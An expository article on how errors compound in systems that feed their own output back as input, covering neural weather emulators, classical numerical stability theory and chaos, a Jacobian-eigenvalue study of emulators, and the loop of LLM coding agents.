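# Compounding Error in Long-Horizon AI Agents and the Theory of Numerical Stability

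## Systems that run on their own output

Compounding error is the build-up of mistakes in a system that uses its last output as its next input. Scientific computing has long faced this problem. A program that simulates the flow of air or water computes the flow a short time ahead, uses the result as its new starting point, and repeats this thousands of times, so a small inaccuracy near the beginning can affect every later result. Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies such computations, has a theory of when these inaccuracies shrink and when they grow until they dominate the result.

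Two newer kinds of system contain the same loop. A neural emulator is a neural network that advances a physical state by one time step, in place of a conventional simulation program. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, and software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. A rollout is a run in which a system repeatedly takes its last output as its next input. Researchers who build emulators have adopted the older theory and extended it. It is far less clear how much of the theory holds for agents, partly because an agent's "state" is harder to define.

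### One step of a weather emulator

The most prominent emulators forecast the weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in its daily operations since 25 February 2025, and moved to a second version on 12 May 2026.

The network described in *AIFS 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) takes in two snapshots of the global atmosphere, one from six hours ago and one from now, and produces a snapshot for six hours ahead. To forecast further, the software uses the new snapshot as "now" and the old "now" as "six hours ago", then runs the network again. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps and about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. The current ensemble version produces 51 forecasts side by side, and each covers 15 days, or 60 steps, according to the model card, ECMWF's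 *AIFS ENS v2*. Some emulators run for much longer. NVIDIA says its FourCastNet V2 remains stable over 1,460 steps, or a year of simulated time.

The state here is a long list of numbers. In AIFS 1.1 it holds temperature, humidity, two components of wind and geopotential (roughly, the height at which the air has a given pressure) at 13 levels of the atmosphere, for points about a quarter of a degree apart, along with surface quantities such as pressure and soil moisture. The network also outputs rainfall and cloud cover, but it never takes them as input, so an error in rainfall does not affect later steps the way an error in temperature does.

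Clare, Hahner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that AIFS starts each forecast from the analysis of ECMWF's physics-based system, which is that system's best estimate of the current atmosphere. The network then computes each later state from its own output. It still receives inputs such as terrain, the time of day and incoming sunlight, but no new weather observations until the next forecast begins.

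### One step of an agent

Codex CLI is a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains its loop with an example in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The software combines general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns a tool call, in this case a command to print the README. The software runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

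The context is the text that the model receives at each step. The harness is the software around the model that builds the context, runs the tool calls and stores any memory. Usually the harness only adds to the context, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so past a certain length the Codex harness replaces the whole history with a shorter representation. Bolin calls this operation compaction. A weather rollout has no equivalent operation. Compaction can remove an old mistake from the context, or it can remove the later note that corrected the mistake.

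The literature defines an agent's state in at least three ways. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, define it as the context. The model maps the context to an action, the outside world responds, and an "interaction rule" incorporates the response into the next context. They note that this rule is unknown, only partly observed and outside the model's control. This makes it much harder to analyse the loop as engineers analyse an aircraft. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, add any persistent memory to the state and point out that the model receives only the part that the harness gives it. The widest definition comes from reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, define the state as the full state of the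 world, of which the agent gets an observation.

How the state is defined matters for tracking errors. Bolin remarks that the main product of a coding agent is often the code it leaves on the disk, and a wrong line in a file stays there after every trace of it has gone from the context. If the state were only the context, that error would seem to disappear and then reappear without a cause when the agent next opened the file. The wide definition is therefore probably the right one for studying how errors propagate, even though nobody can write such a state down. The agent also has an advantage over an emulator, because its tools bring in new information at every step, such as a failing test or an error message, while an emulator gets none during a forecast.

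### One-step error and accumulated error

When an emulator takes one step from a correct state, the gap between its result and the truth is the one-step error. As it keeps running, the distance between the state it has reached and the state it should have reached is the accumulated error. The two errors are equal after the first step but can differ enormously after that.

Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, set out the relation between them. Write G for the true rule that advances the physical system by one step and N for the network that imitates it. Let u be the correct state at some moment and v the state that the rollout has reached. The error one step later is G(u) − N(v). Adding and subtracting N(u) splits it into two parts:

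G(u) − N(v) = [G(u) − N(u)] + [N(u) − N(v)]

The first bracket is the one-step error, since the true rule and the network both start from the correct state. The second bracket applies the network to two states, the correct one and the rollout's, and gives the gap between the two outputs. The true rule does not appear in the second bracket, which depends only on how the network responds to a change in its input. A network can therefore do very well on the first bracket and very badly on the second. Ainslie and colleagues observe that training and validation control only the first, and that developers rarely examine the second.

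The reason is that in standard training, every input comes from a conventional solver. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) describes the usual recipe, which is to run the solver, cut its output into pairs of consecutive states, and train the network to predict the second state in each pair from the first. Because the network never receives its own output during this training, u and v are always the same and the second bracket is always zero. Developers know about the problem, and AIFS 1.1 had a second training phase that used rollouts. But Moldovan and colleagues report only about 7,900 updates on rollouts, roughly 3 percent of the total, compared with 260,000 on single steps, and the longest rollout had 12 steps.

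When ECMWF prepared an update of the physics-based system that provides AIFS's starting state, Clare and colleagues found that errors in two-metre temperature from the first version of AIFS rose by up to 20 percent, even though only the character of the network's input had changed. A network that runs on its own output also receives a different kind of input from the one it trained on.

Language models learn in much the same way at first. In pretraining, and later when developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of an existing text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that however wrong the prediction is, the next input is still the true text. This is called teacher forcing. Amo Alonso and Pavone interpret it in control engineering terms as a correction that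 removes the entire deviation at every step, so training gives no information about how the deviation would have developed. Teacher forcing is still useful because a computer can process every position of a text at once, without waiting for a rollout, and the training signal stays well behaved. The same reset occurs at the level of actions when developers train an agent on an expert's recorded actions, since each new step begins from what the expert did.

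Reinforcement learning is the exception because the model trains on its own output. The older preference-based form ended each episode after a single response. The survey by Zhang and colleagues contrasts this with newer training in which an agent acts over many steps. Accumulated error counts in this newer training, but the simplest version gives one score for the whole run, so the developer cannot tell from a low score whether the model makes many mistakes or makes few and handles them badly.

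### The recursion and its three regimes

A single equation is enough to show why the second bracket deserves attention. Replace the whole state by one number, let e(n) be the accumulated error after n steps, and suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a fixed amplification factor a and then adds a fixed one-step error ε:

e(n+1) = a·e(n) + ε

The rollout starts from a correct state, so e(0) = 0. Then e(1) = ε, e(2) = aε + ε, e(3) = a²ε + aε + ε, and so on. Each mistake enters at size ε and picks up another factor of a at every later step. The sum is a geometric series:

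e(n) = ε(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

If a is exactly 1, the formula does not apply and the sum is nε. The table uses ε = 0.001 and three values of a that differ by one percent.

| Amplification factor a | Error after 12 steps | After 60 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.060 | 1.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.013 | 0.082 | about 2,096 |

When a is below 1, the system is in the damped regime. Old mistakes fade as new ones replace them, and the error levels off at ε/(1 − a), which is 0.1 here. When a = 1, the regime is neutral, and each mistake stays at its original size, so the total error grows linearly. When a is above 1, the error grows exponentially.

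All three systems have the same one-step error, so single-step tests cannot distinguish them. A short rollout is little better, since the best and worst rows are only about 12 percent apart after 12 steps, the longest rollout used to train AIFS 1.1. After 1,000 steps, they differ by a factor of around 20,000.

Making the network accurate enough to halve ε also halves the error in every row. In the growing regime, this only delays the error. With a = 1.01, the rollout reaches the old level of error about 70 steps later, while lowering a from 1.01 to 1 cuts the final error by a factor of about 2,000. Early mistakes contribute most in this regime. The first 70 account for half of the error at step 1,000, whereas with a = 0.99 about 95 percent of it comes from the last 300 steps.

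The recursion assumes that the error is small, so the figure of 2,096 should not be taken literally as a forecast error. Ainslie and colleagues make the same assumption when they drop the higher-order terms. In reality, a weather forecast can be no more wrong than the weather of some unrelated day. Real one-step errors also partly cancel. The amplification changes from step to step and from one part of the state to another, so the full theory uses a matrix instead of a single number. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so two nearly identical states drift apart even under the exact laws of physics. A perfect emulator would have to reproduce that drift, so a growing error indicates a fault only when it grows faster than the physics alone would cause.

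A coding agent's errors can fall into each of the regimes. If the agent writes a wrong line, runs the tests and repairs it, the error is damped. If the wrong line sits in a file that nothing else uses, the error persists unchanged. If the agent writes ten more files that depend on the line, the error grows. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses its title phrase for the shortfall that appears when a model that is strong on single steps has to complete a long task. This looks much like the difference between one-step and accumulated error.

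But the recursion needs e to be a numerical distance from one correct state, and a program can be written correctly in many ways. In their paper on harnesses, Zhang and colleagues instead measure distance from the whole set of states consistent with the goal. They define an agent run as stable if its expected distance from that set never increases. They leave the distance measure to be chosen for each task, and choosing it is most of the difficulty. It is also not obvious that a single factor a could describe a run in which one step prints a file, the next deletes a directory and a third replaces the entire context with a summary. This leaves the questions of whether an agent has an amplification factor at all and, if so, which regime it is in.

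## What stability means in numerical analysis

Numerical analysis gives the amplification factor an exact meaning, at least for simple equations. A differential equation specifies how fast a quantity changes, and a solver uses that rate to advance the quantity step by step. Errors can grow from one step to the next until they ruin the result, which few people would guess without having tried it. Trefethen (1994), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Convergence*, notes that Lewis Fry Richardson, whose 1922 book set out how to compute the weather, never discovered this problem. Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy found a necessary condition for avoiding it in 1928, before there were digital computers, and John von Neumann clarified the problem in the 1940s.

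### Consistency, stability and convergence

Lax and Richtmyer (1956), in *Survey of the Stability of Linear Finite Difference Equations*, put the theory into its standard form. As before, G is the true rule that advances the system by one step. Let S be the solver's rule and h the step length, so reaching time T takes n = T/h steps.

A solver is consistent if its one-step error shrinks faster than the step does, meaning that the difference between S(u) and G(u), divided by h, goes to zero as h does. It is stable if there is a fixed number K such that a run up to time T never multiplies any state by more than K, however many steps the run is divided into. It is convergent if, for every starting state, the computed result at time T approaches the true one as h goes to zero. Convergence therefore concerns the error accumulated over a run, whereas consistency covers only a single step from a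 correct state. Stability does not depend on the true rule, so one can check it without knowing which equation the solver is meant for.

By the Lax equivalence theorem, a consistent solver for a linear, well-posed problem converges if and only if it is stable. In a linear problem, adding two solutions gives another solution. In a well-posed problem, a solution exists, is unique, and changes by no more than a fixed multiple of any small change to the starting state.

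The proof that stability is enough takes only a few lines. The accumulated error after n steps is a sum with one term for each step i, from 0 to n − 1:

Sⁿu − Gⁿu = Σ Sⁿ⁻¹⁻ⁱ (S − G) Gⁱu

Here Gⁱu is the true state after i steps, (S − G)Gⁱu is the one-step error from that state, and the remaining power of S carries that error to the end of the run. Expanding the sum cancels all the intermediate terms. By consistency, each one-step error is at most δh, where δ goes to zero with h. By stability, the later steps multiply it by at most K. There are T/h such errors, so the total is at most (T/h)·K·δh = KδT, which also goes to zero. The same argument gives the rate of convergence. Halving the step size doubles the number of errors, so if it also cuts each one by a factor of eight, the accumulated error falls by a factor of four.

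Consistency without stability is worthless, and the classic example is a solver that looks excellent on paper. Wanner (2006), in *Dahlquist's classical papers on stability theory*, recounts how the Swedish mathematician Germund Dahlquist examined the most accurate explicit formula that computes each new value from the previous two. On the trivial equation y' = 0, whose solution is a constant, the formula reduces to

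y(n+2) = −4y(n+1) + 5y(n)

If both earlier values are right, the next one is too. But if the latest value is off by e, the errors that follow are −4e, 21e, −104e and 521e, and each is soon about −5 times the one before. A rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place grows to the size of the solution in about 24 steps. Shortening the step makes the final error larger, because the run then needs more steps to cover the same time.

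The theorem has two limits that matter for emulators. It covers only linear problems, as Trefethen stresses, while neural networks and the equations of fluid flow are nonlinear. In practice, people apply the theory to small errors around a given state, where a smooth nonlinear rule is nearly linear. The theorem also describes only what happens as the step goes to zero. Köhler points out that the emulators he studies have a fixed time step built in. AIFS does too, so its users cannot shorten its six-hour step to see whether the forecast converges. For such systems, the useful question is how errors behave at the fixed step.

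### Stability at a fixed step

The equation y' = −100y describes a quantity that decays very quickly. Over a time h, the true solution shrinks by a factor of e^(−100h). The simplest solver, explicit Euler, takes the rate at the start of the step and applies it to the whole step:

y(n+1) = y(n) − 100h·y(n) = (1 − 100h)·y(n)

With h = 0.019 the factor is −0.9, so the computed value decays but changes sign at every step, which the true solution never does. With h = 0.021 the factor is −1.1, and after 100 steps the computed value is almost 14,000 times as large as at the start, while the true solution has shrunk to about 10⁻⁹¹ of its initial value. The limit is h = 0.02, where the factor is −1 and the computed value changes sign at every step without growing or shrinking.

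LeVeque (2007), in *Absolute Stability for Ordinary Differential Equations*, has an example that isolates the effect of amplification. His equation is

u' = λ(u − cos t) − sin t, with u = 1 at the start

The solution is cos t for any value of λ, so explicit Euler also makes the same one-step error for any λ. Only the amplification factor, 1 + hλ, differs. LeVeque ran 2,000 steps of length 0.001:

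| λ | Amplification factor | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00045 |
| −10 | 0.99 | 0.000016 |
| −2,100 | −1.1 | about 10⁷⁶ |

With λ = −2,100, reducing the step size by less than 3 percent, from 0.000976 to 0.00095, lowered the error from about 10³⁶ to 0.0000003.

Explicit Euler is convergent for this equation, so in theory a small enough step gives a good answer. But LeVeque shows that the usual convergence proof guarantees no accuracy here until the step is below 10⁻¹⁸²⁵. He therefore uses a second notion, absolute stability, which requires the factor to have a magnitude of at most 1 at the step actually used.

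Implicit Euler avoids the limit by using the rate at the end of the step:

y(n+1) = y(n) − 100h·y(n+1), and so y(n+1) = y(n)/(1 + 100h)

At h = 0.021 the factor is about 0.32, compared with a true value of 0.12, and for this equation it stays below 1 for any step size. However, the unknown new value appears on both sides of the formula. Solving for it takes one division for a single linear equation, but for a large nonlinear system the solver has to find the new state by iteration at every step.

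The extra work is worthwhile for stiff equations, which combine very fast and very slow changes. An explicit solver must take steps short enough for the fast part even after that part has died out. The lecture notes *Numerical Methods for Stiff Ordinary Differential Equations* emphasise that the difficulty comes from the solver and that the equations themselves are well behaved. Dahlquist (1963), in *A Special Stability Problem for Linear Multistep Methods*, called a solver A-stable if its results decay for every step length whenever the true solution decays. He proved that no explicit linear multistep method is A-stable and that the A-stable implicit ones are at most second-order accurate.

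A stable method can still give wrong answers. When implicit Euler is applied to y' = +100y with h = 0.03, it multiplies the computed value by 1/(1 − 3) = −0.5 at each step, so the computed value decays to zero while the true one grows about twentyfold per step. Similarly, a weather emulator that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable but useless for forecasting.

### Why the smallest scales fail first

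A weather state has millions of numbers, so a single factor is not enough. Von Neumann's method is to split an error into waves of different lengths and compute a factor for each. The standard example is the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out along a rod. Suppose the solver stores the temperature at points a distance Δx apart and takes steps of length Δt. The explicit rule is

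u(j, n+1) = u(j, n) + r·[u(j+1, n) − 2u(j, n) + u(j−1, n)], with r = Δt/Δx²

The index j numbers the points and n numbers the steps. At each step, the value at each point moves towards the average of its two neighbours. It lands exactly on that average when r = 1/2 and overshoots it when r is larger.

Now let the error be a wave with wavenumber k, meaning that its value at point j is proportional to e^(ikjΔx). The three terms in the bracket multiply the wave by e^(ikΔx) − 2 + e^(−ikΔx), which equals −4 sin²(kΔx/2). One step therefore multiplies the whole wave by

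g(k) = 1 − 4r·sin²(kΔx/2)

For very long waves, the sine is close to 0 and the factor is close to 1. The shortest wave on the grid alternates between high and low at successive points. Its sine squared is 1, so its factor is 1 − 4r, which is below −1 when r exceeds 1/2. The table gives the factors just past that limit, at r = 0.51, along with those of the exact equation and of the implicit rule, whose factor is 1/(1 + 4r·sin²(kΔx/2)).

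| Wavelength in grid spacings | Exact equation | Explicit rule | Implicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.284 | −0.020 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.007 | −1.04 | 0.329 |

The explicit rule handles long waves well, and only waves shorter than about 2.2 grid spacings grow. But at 4 percent growth per step, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches about 10 within 1,000 steps, and a zigzag pattern swamps the smooth solution. For most of the run, the error is too small to notice in the temperatures.

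The blow-up happens at the short end for the same reason as in the Euler example. Each wave obeys its own equation of the form y' = −λy, and λ is largest for the shortest wave. Under the true equation, that wave decays almost at once, too fast for an explicit rule to follow. The shortest wave is not always the one that blows up, though. Trefethen shows a different scheme, for a travelling wave, in which a pattern four grid points long blows up.

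A finer grid also takes more computation, because halving Δx means dividing Δt by four to keep r the same. Equations with higher derivatives require an even larger cut in Δt. Ainslie and colleagues calculate that for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a common chaotic test problem with a fourth derivative, explicit Euler would be unstable by three orders of magnitude at the grid and step they gave their networks.

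Strictly, von Neumann's analysis requires a linear rule with the same coefficients everywhere on a regular grid. Lax and Richtmyer mention that people who make actual calculations often assume it holds far more widely, "so far apparently without misfortune". They also insist that the condition allows the factors to exceed 1 by an amount proportional to the step. Over a fixed time T, such factors multiply to at most e^(cT) for some constant c, however short the steps. Without this allowance, the condition would rule out correct solvers for equations whose true solutions grow.

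### When every eigenvalue is below 1 and errors still grow

On a regular grid, waves do not mix, so each is multiplied by its own factor. In general, one step multiplies a small error by a matrix, the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the step's output with respect to its input. An eigenvector of this matrix is an error pattern that keeps its shape during a step, and its eigenvalue is the factor that multiplies it. The spectral radius is the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues. If it is below 1 and the matrix stays the same from step to step, every error eventually dies out.

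It may grow a good deal first. Trefethen gives this matrix, whose eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8:

A = [0.9  1; 0  0.8]

If an error starts at 0 in the first component and 1 in the second, one step turns it into (1, 0.8), the next gives (1.7, 0.64), and after six steps it is about (2.69, 0.26). It takes about 22 steps to become smaller than it was at the start. The error grows at first because each step adds the full value of the second component to the first before shrinking the second.

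The eigenvectors of this matrix, (1, 0) and (−10, 1), point almost along the same line. The small error (0, 1) is ten times the first plus the second, a sum of two large pieces that nearly cancel. The pieces shrink by different factors at each step, 0.9 and 0.8, so they stop cancelling as closely and the error grows at first. In a normal matrix, whose eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, the pieces cannot cancel, so every error shrinks at every step if all eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude.

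Trefethen considers the growth here, a factor of about 2.8 at its peak, too small to matter, but other matrices have far higher peaks. In a nonlinear system, a temporary peak can push the error past the size at which the linear analysis holds, and the error may then never decay as that analysis predicts. Trefethen judges that in practice solvers more often become unstable because of boundary conditions or nonlinearity. Temporary growth may be more dangerous for emulators, since Ainslie and colleagues describe non-normal Jacobians as typical of neural networks.

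A rollout adds a further complication because the Jacobian depends on the state and changes from step to step. LeVeque warns that eigenvalues can be misleading when the Jacobian changes quickly. As an extreme example, the matrices [0  2; 0  0] and [0  0; 2  0] both have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice erases any error, but alternating them can multiply an error by four every two steps.

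### Instability, chaos and bias

The exact solution of the heat equation decays, so any growth in the computed solution comes from the solver. In a chaotic system, the exact equations themselves amplify small differences. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures the average rate of this amplification. Two states that start a tiny distance d apart are roughly d·e^(λt) apart after time t, and a positive λ indicates chaos.

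A simple chaotic rule is to double a number between 0 and 1 and drop the whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. A small difference between two starting values doubles at each step, which gives a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Two values that start one millionth apart are about half the interval apart after 19 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten steps, and a better solver can't help because the rule is already exact.

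The difference between neighbouring chaotic trajectories stops growing once it is as large as the system allows, because the trajectories remain within a bounded set of states, the attractor. *Learning Dissipative Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantees* (2024) points out that a system whose states run off to infinity usually does not count as chaotic. Winds of 10⁷⁶ metres per second in a computed atmosphere are therefore a sign of an unstable method and cannot be explained by chaos.

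The atmosphere may be less predictable than a single exponent suggests. Lorenz (1969) proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that no observer could distinguish certain deterministic fluid systems from nondeterministic ones. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* summarises the mechanism as errors spreading from small scales to larger ones and doubling faster at smaller scales. Suppose an error takes a day to spread from one scale to the next larger one, half a day from the scale below, a quarter of a day from the scale below that, and so on. The total is less than two days, however small the scale at which the error begins. Observing ever finer detail would then barely extend how far ahead the flow can be predicted.

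Researchers dispute how far this limits real forecasts. *A generalization of Lorenz's model* records the main objection, that Lorenz used the equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a kind of turbulence that does not fit it. Durran and Gingrich (2014) simulated two winter storms and found that large-scale errors dominated. They suspect that errors in the broad pattern often limit forecasts, in addition to errors that spread from the smallest scales.

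A biased method makes an error in the same direction at every step. If an emulator made the global mean temperature 0.001 degrees too high at each step, and later steps neither damped nor amplified the excess, the model would be about 1.5 degrees too warm after a year of six-hour steps. The run would not blow up, and two runs with slightly different starts need not separate any faster than they should. The implicit rule for the heat equation has a milder bias. As Köhler notes, it always damps waves less than the exact equation does, and shortening the step does not entirely remove the error, because part of it comes from the grid.

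Pairs of forecasts can be used to distinguish instability, chaos and bias. Lorenz (1982) describes the common practice of starting a model from two similar states and treating the distance between the runs as the forecast error. The same procedure can be applied to the emulator and to a trusted high-resolution solver. If the emulator's two runs separate much faster than the solver's, the emulator is unstable. If both pairs separate at the same rate, the growth comes from the chaos of the system itself. If the emulator's pair separates at the right rate but its long-run averages drift away from the solver's, the emulator is biased. A model can have more than one of these problems, and the comparison depends on the solver's accuracy. Lorenz (1975) remarked that theory guarantees that predictability is eventually lost but does not give the rate, and that the first estimates of the rate came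 from very crude models.

### Losing the trajectory and keeping the statistics

An accurate emulator of a chaotic system makes nearby states diverge, so its own small errors also grow and it inevitably loses the exact trajectory. Reducing its amplification factor below 1 would stop the errors from growing, but the emulator would no longer reproduce the system's chaotic dynamics.

A simulation's statistics can remain accurate even after its trajectory is wrong. For almost every starting value, the doubling rule spends a tenth of its steps between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. In systems with this property, called ergodic, long averages along any two typical trajectories agree. *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors* (2023) notes that accurate forecasts are impossible far beyond the Lyapunov time, which is one divided by the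 Lyapunov exponent, but that the data still have fixed statistics a network can learn. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) makes matching those statistics, rather than trajectories, the explicit goal of training. A weather model could similarly get the number of rainy days next year about right without being able to forecast rain on a given day.

It is not obvious that a rollout that makes an error at every step should have the right statistics. One reason to expect it is shadowing: in some chaotic systems, a slightly wrong trajectory always stays close to a true trajectory with a slightly different start. The doubling rule shows how. Suppose that a rollout adds an error e₀ in its first step, e₁ in its second, and so on, none larger than ε. Ignoring the dropping of whole parts,

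x(n+1) = 2x(n) + e(n)

If the exact rule starts from x(0) + e₀/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/8 + … instead of x(0), one doubling takes it to x(1) + e₁/2 + e₂/4 + …, and the same pattern repeats at every later step. This new trajectory stays within ε(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = ε of the rollout, while the exact trajectory from x(0) separates from both. The rollout is therefore a wrong forecast for its own starting state but a nearly perfect one for a starting state at most ε away.

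Shadowing does not guarantee that a rollout has the right statistics, because the true trajectory near it may be atypical. The doubling rule gives an example on an ordinary computer. The machine stores 0.1 as a fraction with denominator 2⁵⁵, and doubling it involves no rounding. After 55 steps the result is exactly 0, and it stays 0. This is a true trajectory of the rule, with no one-step error after the start, but its statistics are completely wrong.

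*When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) addresses this problem for neural networks, proving that a learned model has the right statistics if the trajectories that shadow it are typical. This helps explain why a network trained to match the true system's Jacobian as well as its next state can have accurate statistics, even though it never sees long-term patterns during training. In the experiments, though, Jacobian matching did not give accurate statistics for systems in which atypical shadowing trajectories were likely.

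## Jacobian eigenvalues as a test of neural emulators

A numerical analyst can often tell whether a solver is stable before running it, because its formula gives the amplification factors. A neural emulator is too complicated to analyse by hand, so developers usually run it for thousands of steps and see whether it blows up. But software can compute a trained network's Jacobian by automatic differentiation, and then the Jacobian's eigenvalues. Ainslie and colleagues tested how much one can learn about a rollout from those eigenvalues before running it.

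### From one factor to a product of Jacobians

Their analysis starts from the split of the error into the network's new mistake and its response to the old ones. While the accumulated error e(n) is small, that response is nearly linear, and

e(n+1) = ε(n) + J(n)·e(n)

Here ε(n) is the one-step error from the correct state at step n, and J(n) is the network's Jacobian at that state. This is the single-factor recursion with the matrix J(n) in place of the factor a. J(n) contains derivatives with respect to the state, with the network's weights held fixed, whereas training uses derivatives with respect to the weights.

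Three steps after a correct start, the error is

e(3) = ε(2) + J(2)ε(1) + J(2)J(1)ε(0)

After n steps, the first error has been multiplied by n − 1 Jacobians. Computing their product would require the whole correct trajectory, so Ainslie and colleagues replace it with powers of the spectral radius of J at the starting state. They report that this radius varies little across 100 random starting states. The replacement is still a large simplification, because the Jacobian changes from step to step.

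### Predicting the next state or its rate of change

A direct-step model outputs the next state itself. In an integration-constrained model, the network F outputs a rate of change, and a conventional integrator turns the rate into a step. With explicit Euler and a step length h, the whole step is

N(u) = u + h·F(u)

For a direct-step model, J is simply the derivative of the network, and nothing limits its eigenvalues. For the integrated model,

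J = I + h·A

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every error unchanged, and A is the derivative of F. If A has an eigenvalue of 2 and h is 0.001, the corresponding eigenvalue of J is 1.002.

Researchers were using integrators inside networks before anyone had worked out how integrators affect the eigenvalues. *Learning continuous models for continuous physics* (2022) trained two networks on a simple oscillator, one with explicit Euler and one with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4), which combines four estimates of the rate within each step. It then tested both networks with steps ten times shorter than in training, and only the RK4 network passed. The Euler network fails because it can only reproduce the data at steps of 0.1 by learning a slightly wrong rate that offsets Euler's error. With steps of 0.01, that rate makes the oscillation lose about 4 percent of its amplitude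 per unit of time, while the true oscillation loses none.

In *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023) put RK4 inside an emulator of a simplified two-layer atmosphere. RK4 slowed error growth for about 30 days, but the forecasts were unphysical by day 60, and long runs were stable only with further corrections. Their formulas do not multiply the network's output by a small h, so the integrator alone did not keep J close to the identity. They stressed that no theory explained how errors pass through such models. Chattopadhyay and Hassanzadeh later announced such a theory in a conference abstract, *Eigen analysis of neural autoregressive models of multi-scale chaotic systems*, and the 2026 paper gives the results.

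### Twenty-nine emulators of one equation

The test system is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation on a line of 1,024 points. It produces chaos because one term makes long waves grow, another damps short waves very strongly, and a third moves energy between them. Ainslie and colleagues trained 29 emulators on 150,000 snapshots from a conventional solver. Two are direct-step models, a plain fully connected network (MLP) and a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which processes the field partly as waves. The other 27 are integrated models. Of these, 24 each pair one of the same two network types with one of three explicit integrators and one of four loss functions, and three use implicit Euler. Nearly all the emulators take steps of 0.001 time units.

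An eigenvalue λ of J measures growth per step, so it cannot be compared between models with different step lengths h. The paper therefore converts it to a growth rate per unit of time, σ = ln|λ|/h, which has the same units as a Lyapunov exponent.

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Growth rate σ | Error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct MLP | 1.0493 | 48.1 | 0.59 |
| Direct FNO | 1.0620 | 60.2 | 0.034 |
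| MLP with Euler | 1.00018 | 0.18 | 0.0013 |
| FNO with Euler | 1.00020 | 0.20 | 0.00011 |

None of the 27 integrated models has a growth rate above 0.34. The true system's largest Lyapunov exponent is of order 0.1, so the integrated models amplify errors at roughly the same rate as the true system, while the direct models amplify them about 500 times faster than it does. If nothing stopped it, an error would grow in one unit of time by a factor of about 10²¹ at a rate of 48.1, and by 40 percent at a rate of 0.34.

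When J is almost the identity, old errors stay nearly the same size. Over a few short steps the one-step error hardly changes either, so the accumulated error after p steps is about p copies of the first:

‖e(p)‖ ≈ p·‖e(1)‖

This is the neutral regime, and the derivation requires p·h to be much smaller than 1. The integrated models fit the line closely after 2 and 11 steps, scatter around it after 101, and depart from it in both directions after 1,001, when p·h reaches 1. The law therefore fails roughly when that condition does. The Lyapunov time here is about 10 time units, or 10,000 steps, so the law covers only a small part of the time over which the system's chaos becomes important.

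The paper also predicts the error before a rollout, using the geometric series for a single amplification factor. The predicted error after k steps is ‖ε‖(aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1), where a is the largest eigenvalue and ‖ε‖ is the measured size of the first one-step error. At k = 10, the formula matched all 24 explicit integrated models well. But the fraction equals 10.009 with a = 1.0002 and would be 10 with no amplification, so the test would have given the same result without the eigenvalue. Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge that the test checks only the one-step error.

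Most of the early error in these models is the sum of new errors made at each step. At the rate in the table, the MLP with Euler would reach an error of about 1.3 after 10,000 steps without any amplification, and its measured error reaches the difference between two unrelated states at about that point. *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026) uses a similar linearisation but drops the one-step error, assuming that training has made it negligible, and treats the spectral radius as the criterion for collapse. Dropping that term for the integrated models here would leave almost all of their error unexplained.

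### How much of the result comes from the tiny step

With h = 0.001, J = I + h·A has eigenvalues close to 1 for any network whose derivative is moderate, whether or not the network has learned anything. For example, a network that always outputs zero predicts no change, and all its eigenvalues are exactly 1.

Ainslie and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They answer that the linear part of the equation implies a largest eigenvalue of 1.00025, and that the largest eigenvalues of the two Euler models in the table exceed 1 by an amount within a factor of 1.5 of the implied 0.00025. This is decent evidence for those two models. The agreement is much looser across the whole suite, where growth rates at this step length range from 0.01 to 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the linear part. The eigenvalue also does not rank the integrated models by accuracy. The MLP with Euler has a slightly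 smaller eigenvalue than the FNO with Euler but eleven times the error after ten steps.

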